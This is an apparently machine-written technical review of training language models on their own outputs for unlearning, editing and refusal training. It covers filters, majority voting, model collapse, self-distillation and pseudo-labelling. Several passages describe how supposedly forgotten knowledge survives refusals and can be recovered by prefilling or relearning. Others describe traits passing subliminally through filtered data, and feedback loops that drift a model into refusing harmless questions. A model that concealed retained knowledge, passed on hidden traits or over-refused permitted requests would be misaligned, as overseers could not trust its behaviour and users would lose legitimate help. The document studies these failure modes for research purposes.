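# Risks of letting models author their own forgetting and correction targets

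## Unlearning, editing and refusal training when the model supplies the targets

A large language model is a neural network trained to continue text. After the main training run, developers often need to change its behaviour. A person may ask a company to delete personal data, a stored fact may turn out to be wrong, or the model may answer requests that it should decline. The usual remedies are unlearning, editing and refusal training, most versions of which train the model a little more on chosen examples, called training targets. People used to collect or write these targets, but in a growing body of research the model being changed produces them itself. Such self-authored targets can be data to forget, replacement answers, edits or refusals.

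Older work on pseudo-labelling gives a reason for caution. In this method, a model labels unlabelled examples and then trains on its own labels as if they were correct. When a label is wrong, this training can make the model more confident in its mistake, which researchers call confirmation bias. It is less clear what happens when the model's guesses determine what it should forget, what it should answer instead, or when it should refuse.

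### From next-token training to refusal

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the text before it. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside the network, to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. It does this by lowering the loss, which for a single token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The loss is near zero when that probability is near one, and it grows as the probability falls. Fine-tuning continues the same process on a smaller, chosen dataset.

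In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on invented facts that they could later try to remove. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 make up 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. For one author, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, the answer to a question about city and country of birth is Kuwait City, Kuwait. Since Al-Kuwaiti does not exist, a model could have learned this answer only from the fine-tuning data.

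Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned specified material. The examples whose influence should disappear form the forget set, and the examples on which behaviour should stay the same form the retain set. Pang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *LEAF-OPD*, write the general problem as minimising a single sum:

total loss = forget loss + λ × retain loss

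The number λ sets the weight of the retain set, and methods differ mainly in what they put into the two terms. Gradient ascent, a standard baseline, raises the ordinary loss on "Kuwait City, Kuwait" instead of lowering it. This makes the right answer improbable without training the model toward any other answer, and the damage spreads beyond that answer. Maini and colleagues saw their models begin to produce gibberish after two passes through the forget set, even when the method also used retain data. Another option is to lower the loss on a substitute answer, such as "I do not know the answer". This is gentler, but someone or something has to supply the substitute.

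Editing changes a particular fact or behaviour in a trained model without retraining it from scratch. An edit might change Al-Kuwaiti's birthplace to Muscat and leave the rest of the biography alone. Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests. The model's refusal boundary separates the requests it refuses from those it answers, and a model over-refuses when it declines requests it should answer. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) describe refusal training as the primary safeguard against malicious use and note that adversarial prompts can get around it.

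Unlearning, editing and refusal training overlap in practice, and the word "unlearning" often covers all three. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that the word should mean only removing the influence of a precisely specified set of training data. They would class "I don't know" training as refusal and replacement answers as editing. Most of the literature uses the broader sense. Their objection is especially strong when the model writes its own targets, because a model that has learned a new reply about Al-Kuwaiti may still retain the old fact.

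### Four jobs for the model

Suppose a developer must remove knowledge of Al-Kuwaiti from a model and has little to work with except the model itself. The developer could use the model for four jobs.

The developer prompts the model for everything it can produce about Al-Kuwaiti and uses the output as the forget set. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) proposed this method in *RWKU* for cases where nobody can supply the original documents. In *Reveal and Release*, Xie, Teng and colleagues (2025) added an automated search for the prompts that produce the most relevant and varied material. If the output omits Al-Kuwaiti's birthplace, the training doesn't target that fact directly. If it includes an invented literary prize, part of the training goes toward removing knowledge the model never had.

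Machine-written forget data sometimes come from a different model than the one being trained to forget. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) generates a forget set from only the name of a domain, but in its main experiments GPT-4o-mini writes the text and Mistral and Llama models are trained to forget. The model that writes the text has its own gaps and errors, which may differ from those of the model being trained.

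Pang and colleagues use self-distillation, which trains a model to match the outputs of a copy of itself. The teacher copy receives the birthplace question and an instruction saying that the request is privacy-sensitive and calls for a polite refusal. The student copy receives only the question. Extra information given only to the teacher, like this instruction, is called privileged context. The teacher replies, "I'm sorry, I cannot answer that question." The student generates its own answer rather than simply memorising that reply, and at each token training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's.

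**Judging which targets are good enough.** A rule, a reward, a judge model or a person has to decide which self-authored targets enter training. *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* (Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) samples several answers to each question, uses a reward to choose one, fine-tunes the model on it and repeats. The reward is 1 minus the word overlap between the sampled answer and the model's answer before unlearning. If the model originally answered a question about someone's birthplace with "Kuwait City, Kuwait", repeating that answer scores badly, while a statement that no details are available scores well, as does gibberish. The rule is fixed, but the model supplied the answer used for comparison. Had it originally given the wrong answer, "Cairo", the reward would have pushed it away from Cairo, and the true birthplace could have scored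 well.

Pang and colleagues go further in using the model's own probabilities to evaluate it. They measure how much the privacy instruction lowers the teacher's probability for each token of the original, factual answer. If the average drop is too small, they give the teacher some extra refusal training before distillation starts.

**Supplying the retain-side outputs.** Suppose the model should still answer questions about Carmen Montenegro, another invented author, who writes historical fiction. The developer could train on the correct answers, but one method that Maini and colleagues tested instead uses the original model's next-token probabilities on the retain set as the target, and the loss grows as the new model departs from them. Pang and colleagues do much the same with their teacher, this time without the privacy instruction. Both methods train the new model to match earlier behaviour,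 including any mistakes. If the original model described Montenegro as a romance novelist, the new model would be trained to do so too.

### Why developers use self-authored targets

The original data are often unavailable. Jin and colleagues point out that the training corpora of most open models are not public, and that feeding private or copyrighted text back into a model to remove it risks a second leak. Even a developer who has the whole corpus may be unable to find the relevant parts. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, traced the lyrics of "Never Gonna Give You Up" to a Python file, a programming forum and a restaurant review, as well as lyrics sites. In one training corpus, the matching passages were spread over at least 147 documents, and a person asking a company to stop its model from reproducing the song will not have a list of them.

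Letting the model supply the targets also saves experts the work of defining the domain, finding sources and filtering them. Xie and colleagues add that data collected from outside may fit the model poorly, including material it never learned and omitting material it knows.

There is also a statistical argument for using targets the model supplies. A model already gives a fair probability to text sampled from it. Scholten and colleagues argue that fine-tuning on such text shifts the model along its own distribution, while a fixed sentence from another source would move it away from that distribution, and that this helps preserve the model's other abilities. The argument is plausible, but text close to the model's distribution also carries the mistakes in that distribution.

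### An early case: "Who's Harry Potter"

Deriving replacement targets from the model is not new. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) tried to remove J. K. Rowling's novels from Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. They first explained why reversing the loss works badly. When Harry introduces himself with "My name is", penalising his name as the next word mostly damages the model's knowledge of how people introduce themselves. Penalising "Ron" as the name of Harry's best friend just moves the probability to "Hermione".

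So for every token in the books they looked for the word that a model without the books would have predicted. They estimated it in two ways and combined the results:

1. GPT-4 compiled a dictionary of about 1,500 expressions peculiar to the books, each with a generic substitute ("Quidditch" became "Skyball", "Hogwarts" became "Mystic Academy"). The original Llama model then read the translated text, and its next-token scores became a first estimate.
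2. A second copy of the model trained further on the books, which made it even more inclined to continue any text in their style. Wherever this copy scored a token higher than the first estimate did, the method subtracted five times the difference.

The original model trained on the untranslated books, with the highest-scoring token at each position as the label. Training took about one GPU-hour. For the prompt "Harry Potter studies", the probability of "magic" fell from 0.22 to zero within 120 training steps, while scores on general benchmarks fell only slightly.

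Eldan and Russinovich acknowledged that GPT-4 had probably drawn on its own familiarity with the novels, so the labels were only partly self-authored. They also reported that the finished model still listed Hogwarts when asked for fictional schools, and warned that their prompts might miss knowledge that a determined attacker could extract. A few months later, Maini and colleagues cited a follow-up test showing that the method had not completely removed the Harry Potter material.

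### Benchmarks and tests

Four benchmarks recur in this research. TOFU tests whether a method can make a model forget 2, 10 or 20 of 200 invented authors and remember the rest. RWKU uses 200 famous real people as targets and provides neither a forget corpus nor a retain corpus. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) scores six properties, including verbatim copying and how well a method handles repeated removal requests, on BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. WMDP uses several thousand four-option questions as a proxy for hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security.

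Researchers test in several ways for residual knowledge, which is supposedly forgotten information that someone can still recover from a model. A sampling test draws many answers to the same question (Scholten and colleagues draw 100) and measures the worst leak among them. A forced-choice test measures how often the model still picks the correct answer from a fixed list. A prefilling test starts the model's reply with words such as "The answer is:" and measures how much the model reveals when it can't open with its usual refusal. A relearning test fine-tunes the unlearned model briefly and measures how much forgotten material returns. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) train the model on some of the removed facts and then ask about others that nobody could guess from them.

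### The missing answer key

Under the strict definition that Yoon and colleagues defend, unlearning succeeds if the resulting model is indistinguishable from a reference model trained from scratch on the same data without the forget set, or differs from it by no more than a chosen tolerance. TOFU can provide this reference with little compute, because its invented authors enter only at the fine-tuning stage and a second fine-tuning run can leave some of them out. MUSE also has a retrained reference. RWKU and WMDP have none, because their targets come from the main training run, and repeating that run is infeasible for most purposes. The small Llama model in the Harry Potter experiment had taken more than 184,000 GPU-hours to train. Scholten and colleagues doubt that even a single reference model is enough to judge unlearning, because two runs on the same data can produce noticeably different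 models.

If asked where the author Al-Kuwaiti was born, a model with no training data about this author would very likely guess Kuwait from the surname. The faithful target is therefore that half-right guess. A firm refusal would be less faithful, although a test that only counts correct answers would score it higher. An error in a target the model wrote itself is hard to catch because nobody can look up what the model would have said with different training data. Errors in image classification are much easier to catch, since a person can look at the photograph and see that the label is wrong.

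Three questions follow for any training loop of this kind:

- When does it entrench existing behaviour, making it more frequent or harder to change whether or not it is right? The romance novelist on the retain side would be a small instance.
- When does it hide residual knowledge, so that the model declines the birthplace question but completes "The answer is:" with Kuwait City?
- When does it move the refusal boundary unintentionally, so that a model taught to withhold one author's birthplace also stops answering harmless questions about other writers?

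## What theory says about training a model on its own outputs

Suppose a model answers the question about Al-Kuwaiti's birthplace many times, and the developer trains it on every answer. On average the training changes nothing, so the model does not grow surer of Kuwait City. Much of the theory of self-training concerns the conditions under which this no longer holds.

### Unfiltered samples add only noise

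Let p(y) be the probability that the model gives to answer y. Training on y moves the weights in the direction that raises log p(y) fastest. That direction is the gradient, written ∇ log p(y). If the model itself produced y, each answer turns up with probability p(y), and the average direction over all answers is

Σ p(y) ∇ log p(y) = Σ p(y) × ∇p(y) / p(y) = Σ ∇p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = ∇ 1 = 0

The first step uses the derivative of the logarithm. In the last step, the gradient is zero because the probabilities sum to one for any weights.

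Suppose, for example, that a model answers "Kuwait City" (an exact leak) with probability 0.90, gives a paraphrase such as "the capital of Kuwait" (a paraphrased leak) with probability 0.08, and says "I don't know" with probability 0.02. The network computes a score for each answer and converts the scores into these probabilities. Training on an exact leak raises that answer's score in proportion to 0.10 (1 − 0.90), and training on either other answer lowers it in proportion to 0.90. The model produces exact leaks nine times as often as the other two answers combined, so the increases and decreases cancel on average (0.90 × 0.10 = 0.10 × 0.90).

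The balance holds only if the samples come from the current model, under the same prompt, in proportion to its own probabilities. Pseudo-labelling usually breaks it by taking the most probable label every time. A model that gives a label 60% probability then trains as if that label were certain, which introduces confirmation bias. Self-distillation with privileged context breaks the balance by design, because the extra instruction changes the teacher's output probabilities.

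### How noise becomes model collapse

A model trained repeatedly on its own outputs can lose variety, which is one form of model collapse, even when the expected change in each round is zero. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) studies a model that is just a list of word probabilities. In each round, the model produces n words, and a new model adopts the word frequencies in that sample. A word's expected share in the next round equals its current share, but a word missing from the sample gets probability zero and can never return, so every run ends with a single word. Because the expected share stays constant, a word with starting share p₀ has probability p₀ of being the one that survives. *A dynamical systems view of training generative models and the memorization phenomenon* (2026) describes the general case, in which the expected next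 distribution equals the current one, but a process that settles down must settle in a state it cannot leave.

For the birthplace question, the process would make the exact leak, already the most common answer, the only answer in 90% of runs. The paraphrased leak would be the only answer in 8% of runs, and "I don't know" in 2%. Averaged over runs, the model would leak as often as before, so unfiltered self-training is not a way to make it forget.

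Rare items disappear first. Suresh and colleagues proved that a word occurring λ times in the original data survives k rounds with probability at least 1 − exp(−λ/k). After ten rounds, this lower bound is 63% for a word that occurred ten times, but only about 10% for a word that occurred once. The time needed to forget a word grows roughly in proportion to its original count, so collapse is slow when samples are large.

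The calculation assumes that each generation's data replace all earlier data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) confirmed that replacement leads towards collapse, but found that adding each generation's output to the original data avoids it, across a range of model sizes and architectures.

Large language models also decline more gently than the word "collapse" suggests. In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) trained the open OLMo-2 models on their own text for three rounds of a billion tokens each. With text generated from an empty prompt, the 7-billion-parameter model's average score on six benchmarks fell from 59.9 to 58.6, and the 13-billion-parameter model's from 65.3 to 63.6. In a control run, a billion tokens of ordinary text raised the smaller model's score to 60.6, so the training settings did not cause the decline. The researchers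 also tried keeping only the most predictable, the least predictable or the middle third of the text, as measured by the model, but none of these filters raised the model's score above its starting point. They found no consistent link between the variety of the generated text and performance, which suggests that the sampling noise in Suresh's model is at most part of the explanation. They consider the quality of the text more important, and attribute successful self-improvement elsewhere to outside knowledge that people build into the pipeline.

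Unlearning loops are usually short and include retain data, so general collapse is unlikely. The sampling noise on a single forget question can still be large. Ten samples from the model above have an 82% chance of containing no "I don't know". Fine-tuning on those ten would not push the probability of "I don't know" to zero, because the network doesn't simply copy the sample frequencies.

A more serious mismatch concerns what counts as forgetting. In a list of word probabilities, a word with probability zero is gone, but a neural network may keep residual knowledge. The theorems about collapse describe the distribution of outputs, not what the weights retain.

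### The filter sets the direction

Now let a filter accept answer y with probability a(y). The model produces y with probability p(y), so among the accepted samples its share is

p_next(y) = p(y) × a(y) / Σ p(z) × a(z)

where the sum runs over all possible answers z. A model that fits the accepted samples perfectly takes on these shares. The average gradient is no longer zero either. It is Σ p(y) a(y) ∇ log p(y), which by the same steps as before equals ∇ Σ p(y) a(y), the direction that raises the overall acceptance rate. The training therefore optimises whatever the filter measures, although the model never sees the filter's rule.

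Suppose a developer wants the model to forget the birthplace and uses a filter that looks for the words "Kuwait City". The filter misses one in three exact leaks and accepts everything else. Multiplying the starting shares by 1/3, 1 and 1 gives 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02. Dividing each by their total, 0.40, gives the shares after the first round. The later rows come from repeating this calculation.

| Round | Exact leak | Paraphrased leak | "I don't know" | Acceptance rate |
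|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.83 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

The acceptance rate doubles in three rounds and eventually reaches 100%, which is a success by the filter's own measure. Yet the model still reveals the birthplace 85% of the time after three rounds and 80% of the time in the limit, where the filter detects none of the leaks. Paraphrased leaks start out four times as common as "I don't know", and that ratio never changes because the filter treats the two alike.

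A better filter changes the outcome even with the same model and samples. If it caught paraphrased leaks as often as exact ones, "I don't know" would reach 36% after three rounds and 94% after six.

The same arithmetic can change which questions a model refuses. Suppose a model refuses a harmless question 5% of the time, and a safety filter accepts every refusal but wrongly rejects one in three harmless answers. Each round of training on the filtered outputs multiplies the odds of refusal by 1.5. The refusal rate passes 28% after five rounds and reaches 75% after ten, although nobody intended the change.

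Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this result in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. Their motivating example was users of image generators, who see several candidates and keep a favourite. In their model, a person chooses one of K outputs, favouring those with higher reward, and the next model trains on the chosen outputs. Each round multiplies an output's probability by a factor between 0 and K, so choosing among four candidates can at most quadruple it. Average reward rises each round by at least an amount proportional to the variance of the rewards, and stops rising when all the surviving outputs have the same reward. In the limit, the model reproduces its starting distribution, restricted to the highest-reward outputs and rescaled. Here, dividing 0.08 and 0.02 by their sum gives 0.80 and 0.20.

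Scholten and colleagues base their unlearning method on an extension of this theorem. Their version assumes that the model fits its targets without error, that sampling adds no noise, and that the best-scoring answers start with nonzero probability. In practice, the first two assumptions hold only approximately. The third can fail, since a filter has nothing to select if the model never produces an acceptable answer. Even when all three hold, the theorem guarantees maximum reward, which is the same as forgetting only if the reward measures forgetting, and low word overlap with the original answer measures it only roughly.

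Mixing in original data, the standard protection against collapse, works against forgetting if those data contain the fact, because they keep restoring what the filter removes. If half of every round's examples came from the original model's answers to the birthplace question, the exact leak would settle at about 0.63 instead of falling to zero. Original data can still safely stabilize the retain side.

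Ferbach's theorem also requires a fixed filter. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) drops that condition and lets users' preferences change along with the model they are using. This changes the outcomes at which the loop can settle, and the paper identifies drifting preferences and a loss of diversity as risks. The coupling is even closer when a model judges its own targets, because one round of training can change both the answers and the standard they have to meet.

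### Majority voting as a filter

A common way to make a filter without outside information is to sample several answers and treat the most frequent one as correct. Suppose there are two possible answers and the model casts nine independent votes. The label is right if at least five votes are right:

probability of a correct label = Σ C(9, k) × qᵏ × (1 − q)⁹⁻ᵏ, for k from 5 to 9

Here q is the chance that a single answer is right, and C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k votes out of nine. A model that is right 55% of the time produces correct labels about 62% of the time, while one that is right 45% of the time produces them about 38% of the time.

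If training makes the model as accurate as its labels, the next round starts from that accuracy. Over three rounds, the weaker model's accuracy falls from 45% to 38%, 22% and then 3%, while the stronger model's rises from 55% to 62%, 78% and then 97%. Voting amplifies whatever majority already exists, so 50% is an unstable threshold. A model at exactly 50% stays there on average, but any small departure grows by a factor of about 2.5 in the first round.

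With more than two possible answers, the threshold depends on how the errors are spread. If a model is right 40% of the time, the correct answer can still win the vote when the errors scatter over many answers, but it will usually lose when they all fall on one.

For forgetting, voting almost always selects the wrong target. An exact leak that the model produces with probability 0.90 wins a majority of nine votes 99.9% of the time. For correcting a fact, voting helps only where the model already favours the correct answer. For refusals, voting reinforces the model's existing boundary, even if that boundary is wrong. A harmless question that the model refuses in 55% of samples gets the label "refuse" 62% of the time, and repeated training makes the model refuse it consistently. The calculation assumes that votes are independent and that the model generalises from its labels to similar questions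 at the same rate, so the exact percentages shouldn't be taken as forecasts.

### When self-training corrects mistakes

Pseudo-labels can also make a model more accurate, sometimes provably. Most such guarantees require the initial pseudo-labels to be fairly accurate. *Self-Training* (2022), a survey of the field, describes one in which the student comes close to the best possible classifier if it has enough unlabelled data and the initial pseudo-labels have an error rate below a fixed constant.

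Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, explained how neural networks could do this. Their idea is that wrongly labelled examples have correctly labelled neighbours. Two images are neighbours if small permitted changes, such as a crop or a little noise, can make them nearly identical. A class satisfies (a, c)-expansion if every set of examples that makes up at most a fraction a of the class has a neighbourhood that is at least c times as large as the set or covers the whole class.

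The guarantee has three conditions. In every class, less than a third of the pseudo-labels may be wrong. Sets up to the size of the mislabelled part must expand by a factor of more than 3. And the classes must lie apart, so that the true label changes within an example's permitted changes for only a small fraction μ of examples. The student trains to fit the pseudo-labels while also giving neighbouring examples the same label. Its error then obeys

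student's error ≤ 2/(c − 1) × pseudo-label error + 2c/(c − 1) × μ

where c is now the smaller of the expansion factor and one divided by the largest error rate in any class. With 12% of labels wrong in every class, an expansion factor of 6 and a negligible μ, the student's error is at most 4.8%. At c = 3 the bound equals the original error, which is why the factor has to exceed 3.

The proof is a counting argument. Suppose the student keeps the wrong label on a sizeable set of mislabelled examples. Because it must treat neighbours alike, it also gives that label to their neighbours. By expansion, the correctly labelled neighbours outnumber the mislabelled set, so the student disagrees with more pseudo-labels than it would if it corrected the mistake. Wei and colleagues show that well-separated clouds of normally distributed points can meet the expansion condition, and they offer evidence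 from computer-generated images that realistic pictures have similar structure.

The neighbours of a question are its rephrasings. They make forgetting harder, because a model that knows Al-Kuwaiti's birthplace will give it under most phrasings, so most of the targets are wrong. In the example above 98% of them are wrong, but the theorem requires that less than a third be wrong. Consistency training would spread the leak to the few phrasings that didn't already produce the birthplace.

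Refusals may fail the separation condition. Two requests near the refusal boundary can differ by a word and still call for different treatment, but a penalty for treating similar requests differently pushes the model to refuse both or answer both. Editing is the most favourable case, because if a model states a fact correctly under most phrasings and wrongly under a few, the correct majority can fix the wrong answers, as Wei's theorem describes.

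### Repeated self-distillation

Self-distillation often uses the teacher's whole probability distribution as the target, which removes the noise of single samples. If the student also has the same weights and sees the same prompt, it already matches the teacher and learns nothing, so any change must come from another source. In unlearning, that source is usually privileged context, which only the teacher sees. In older work on self-distillation, it was regularisation, a built-in preference for simpler functions.

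Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, analysed what happens when a model's predictions repeatedly become the labels for the next round. Their setting is kernel regression, which fits a curve as a weighted sum of basis functions. Training picks the simplest curve whose average squared error stays within a tolerance. In each round, the part of the labels that belongs to basis function k shrinks by the factor

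dₖ / (c + dₖ)

where dₖ is large for patterns that the method fits easily, and c sets the strength of the regularisation (it is unrelated to Wei's expansion factor). With c = 1, a pattern with dₖ = 9 keeps 90% of its size per round and one with dₖ = 1 keeps half. After four rounds they retain 66% and 6%. In the actual process c grows as the labels shrink, so the losses speed up. Eventually the labels are so small that a flat line at zero satisfies the tolerance, and the model predicts zero from then on.

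A few rounds of training a model on its own outputs can help, because the patterns that vanish first often include noise, but further rounds remove real structure. Mobahi and colleagues found that image classifiers' accuracy on new pictures also rose and then fell over successive rounds, including when they used a loss like the one language models are trained with.

The analysis assumes squared error, a fixed set of inputs and no return to the true labels. Language-model unlearning uses a different loss, seldom runs many rounds, and adds an instruction, which the theory leaves out. Taken as an analogy, the result is still discouraging for forgetting. If well-established patterns survive longest, repeated self-distillation would tend to lose obscure facts the model should keep before it lost a forgetting target such as a famous person's birthplace.

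### Subliminal learning

A filter can only check the text a model writes, and some behaviours pass between models through text that seems unrelated to them. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this effect subliminal learning. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) recount the main experiment in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. A teacher model prompted to love owls wrote sequences of numbers, and the experimenters removed anything that referred to the trait before fine-tuning a student model on the rest. The student then favoured owls when asked about its favourite animal. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning, but mostly when teacher and student started from the same model.

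Cloud's theorem explains why the starting point matters. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, give a short derivation of its core. Let both models start from weights θ₀, and let the teacher's later training move it to θ₀ + Δ. Let the matrix J record how each output that the student must match responds to each weight. For a small Δ, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ. One training step on the squared difference moves the student by

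δ = η JᵀJΔ

where η is the step size. The overlap between the student's step and the teacher's change is then

Δ · δ = η |JΔ|² ≥ 0

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student's first step never moves it away from the teacher. The step moves the student partly towards the teacher whenever the two differ on these outputs, whatever the outputs are about. If the teacher got its trait through one small gradient step on some loss, the student's step also lowers that loss or leaves it unchanged.

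The guarantee covers only one small training step, with teacher and student starting from the same weights. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested longer training on a network that reads handwritten digits and has three spare outputs that stand for no digit. They trained the teacher to recognise digits, and trained the student only to match the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise. The student still classified real digits with 55% accuracy, where guessing gives 10%. On 78% of steps, its updates pointed very slightly towards better digit recognition. When the experimenters removed that part of each update, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student still matched the spare outputs just as well. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, trace the transfer to the layers that the digit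 outputs and the spare outputs share.

The effect is fragile in language models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that it depends on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the weights. The transfer was strongest with a medium-sized add-on and vanished when all the weights were trained. It also depended on the prompt. One student model named wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in training and in 13% with no system prompt, compared with 9% before training. Blank and colleagues likewise saw traits transfer only under low-rank training, and only with optimisers that scale each weight's update separately. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys the signal.

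Self-distillation for unlearning meets the theorem's main condition exactly, because the teacher and student start as copies of the same model. It often meets the practical condition too, since developers commonly use low-rank fine-tuning to save memory. The theorem therefore suggests that if the teacher has had extra refusal training, as it sometimes has in Pang and colleagues' method, its ordinary answers about Carmen Montenegro could pass on some of its tendency to refuse, and filtering those answers would not reveal the problem.

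The other risk arises when the original model supplies the retain-side targets. It then acts as a nearby teacher that still encodes the birthplace, and each training step towards its outputs may undo a little of the forgetting.

How much of a forgotten fact comes back depends on how much the retain-side outputs reveal about it. Zhang and Chen measured something similar with networks that classified both digits and clothing. They taught a teacher network to confuse trousers with sandals, then trained a student to match only its digit outputs. A small fully connected network passed on about 41% of the confusion, wider ones passed on less, and convolutional networks, which process images in local patches, passed on almost none. Questions about one invented author's birthplace and another's genre have much more in common than digits and clothing do, so answers to one may reveal more about the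 other.

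## Experiments with pseudo-labels, from image classifiers to reasoning models

Self-labelling predates deep learning. In 1995 the computational linguist David Yarowsky used it to train a program to distinguish the meanings of ambiguous words. For "plant", the program began with a few seed examples, such as sentences with "life" or "manufacturing" near the word. It learned rules from these, labelled the sentences where its rules were most reliable, added them to its training examples and repeated the process. This bootstrapping, a name that has since reappeared in work on unlearning, was more than 96% accurate without a hand-labelled corpus. Yarowsky also checked labels against the word's other uses in the same document, where a word usually keeps one meaning. This could expose a wrong label without depending on the program's confidence.

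### Confirmation bias in image classifiers

A network that labels photographs has little besides its own predictions to go on. In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) studied confirmation bias, which they defined as overfitting to the network's own incorrect pseudo-labels. A few earlier papers had already used the term. With each new set of labels, the network repeats its mistakes more confidently and becomes harder to correct.

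Their network first trained for ten epochs (passes through the data) on the labelled images alone. It then predicted class probabilities for every unlabelled image and used them as pseudo-labels, which it replaced with new predictions at the end of each epoch. One penalty discouraged the network from putting every image in the same class, which is an easy way to lower the loss while most predictions are still wrong. Another pushed each prediction towards a single class.

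Arazo and colleagues illustrated the problem on "two moons", a toy dataset of points in two interlocking crescents. With 1,000 points and four true labels per crescent, plain pseudo-labelling produced a straight boundary, which cannot separate the crescents. Points on the wrong side got wrong labels, and training on those labels kept the boundary where it was.

Two changes made the boundary follow the crescents. The first was mixup, which trains on blends of two examples and their labels:

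x = δ × x₁ + (1 − δ) × x₂
y = δ × y₁ + (1 − δ) × y₂

Here δ is a random number between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.7, a picture of a cat and a picture of a lorry are blended into one image with the label "70% cat, 30% lorry". Because these labels rarely give one class 100%, the network becomes less confident and reinforces its wrong pseudo-labels less.

The other change was a minimum number of true labels in every batch, the group of examples used in each training step. With 500 labelled images among about 50,000 and batches of 100, an average batch contains one true label, and the other 99 examples train the network on its own predictions. Arazo and colleagues set the minimum at 16 by repeating the labelled images more often. They tested both changes on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. The table gives the percentage of validation images the network got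 wrong.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, 500 labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | CIFAR-100, 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pseudo-labelling | 52.44 | 11.40 | 48.54 |
| With 16 true labels per batch | 35.08 | 10.90 | 46.60 |
| With mixup | 32.10 | 7.16 | 41.80 |
| With both | 13.68 | 6.90 | 38.78 |

Adding true labels to mixup helped most when they were scarce. It cut the error by more than half with 500 labels, but only from 7.16% to 6.90% with 4,000. A network trained on the 500 labels alone had a test error of 43.64%, so plain pseudo-labelling with 500 labels may have been worse than ignoring the unlabelled images, though the settings differed somewhat. Repeating true labels more often did not always help, and with 64 per batch the error rose again to 19.40%.

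How well the remedies worked also depended on the network. Wide ResNet, a different design, still had an error of 29.50% with both changes and 500 labels, because it fitted the wrong pseudo-labels without properly learning the true labels. Further regularisation reduced the error to 10.94%.

### Early mistakes and slow teachers

Pseudo-label accuracy can drop suddenly as the number of true labels falls. In *Training from a Better Start Point*, Wen, Pizarro and Williams (2022) trained a later method, FlexMatch, on the two moons dataset with 20, 10, 5 or 2 true labels per class. The final pseudo-labels were about equally accurate with 20, 10 and 5, but much less accurate with 2. After the first 25 of 200 training iterations, the network corrected few of its remaining mistakes.

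Wen and colleagues then grouped nearby points to make extra pseudo-labels, which they gave the network for five epochs. These outside labels improved the result most when added at the start, before the network had fitted its own mistakes.

Many methods try to keep mistakes out with a confidence threshold. They use a pseudo-label only if the network gives its top class a high enough probability. This removes low-confidence labels but keeps the confident mistakes that confirmation bias produces.

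The "mean teacher" method, which Tarvainen and Valpola introduced in 2017, separates the teacher from the student by making the teacher's weights a running average of the student's past weights. In a comparison by Arazo and colleagues using 500 CIFAR-10 labels, mean teachers had a test error of 27.45%, compared with 43.64% for training on the labels alone and 8.80% for Arazo and colleagues' own finished method. Averaging smooths out a brief mistake in the student, but if the student keeps making the mistake, the teacher gradually adopts it, and a later correction reaches the teacher just as slowly. An averaged teacher can therefore prolong an error, although the comparison doesn't isolate that effect.

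In *CLS*, Yao, Shen and colleagues (2022) trained two networks from different random starting weights to make them more independent, and let each learn from the other's labels. Two such networks tend to make different mistakes, so one can sometimes correct the other. The networks exchanged only high-confidence labels, because forcing them to agree on everything would remove this advantage. Self-distillation in unlearning usually has less independence, since teacher and student start as the same model.

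### Language models that reward their own majority

By 2023, researchers were also using majority votes as pseudo-labels for language models that solve mathematics problems step by step, usually for only one or a few rounds of training. In 2025, several groups continued the process for longer with reinforcement learning, in which the model samples several answers, each answer receives a reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. The reward normally comes from comparing the answer with a known correct one. In test-time reinforcement learning, a method by Zuo and colleagues (2025), an answer instead earns a reward of 1 if it matches the majority answer among the model's own samples and 0 otherwise.

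In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tested nearly the same idea on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open seven-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. At each step, the model answered 16 problems 32 times each. On two of three training sets, the self-rewarded model's best scores on new competition problems were about twice the original model's and matched those of a model trained with the correct answers.

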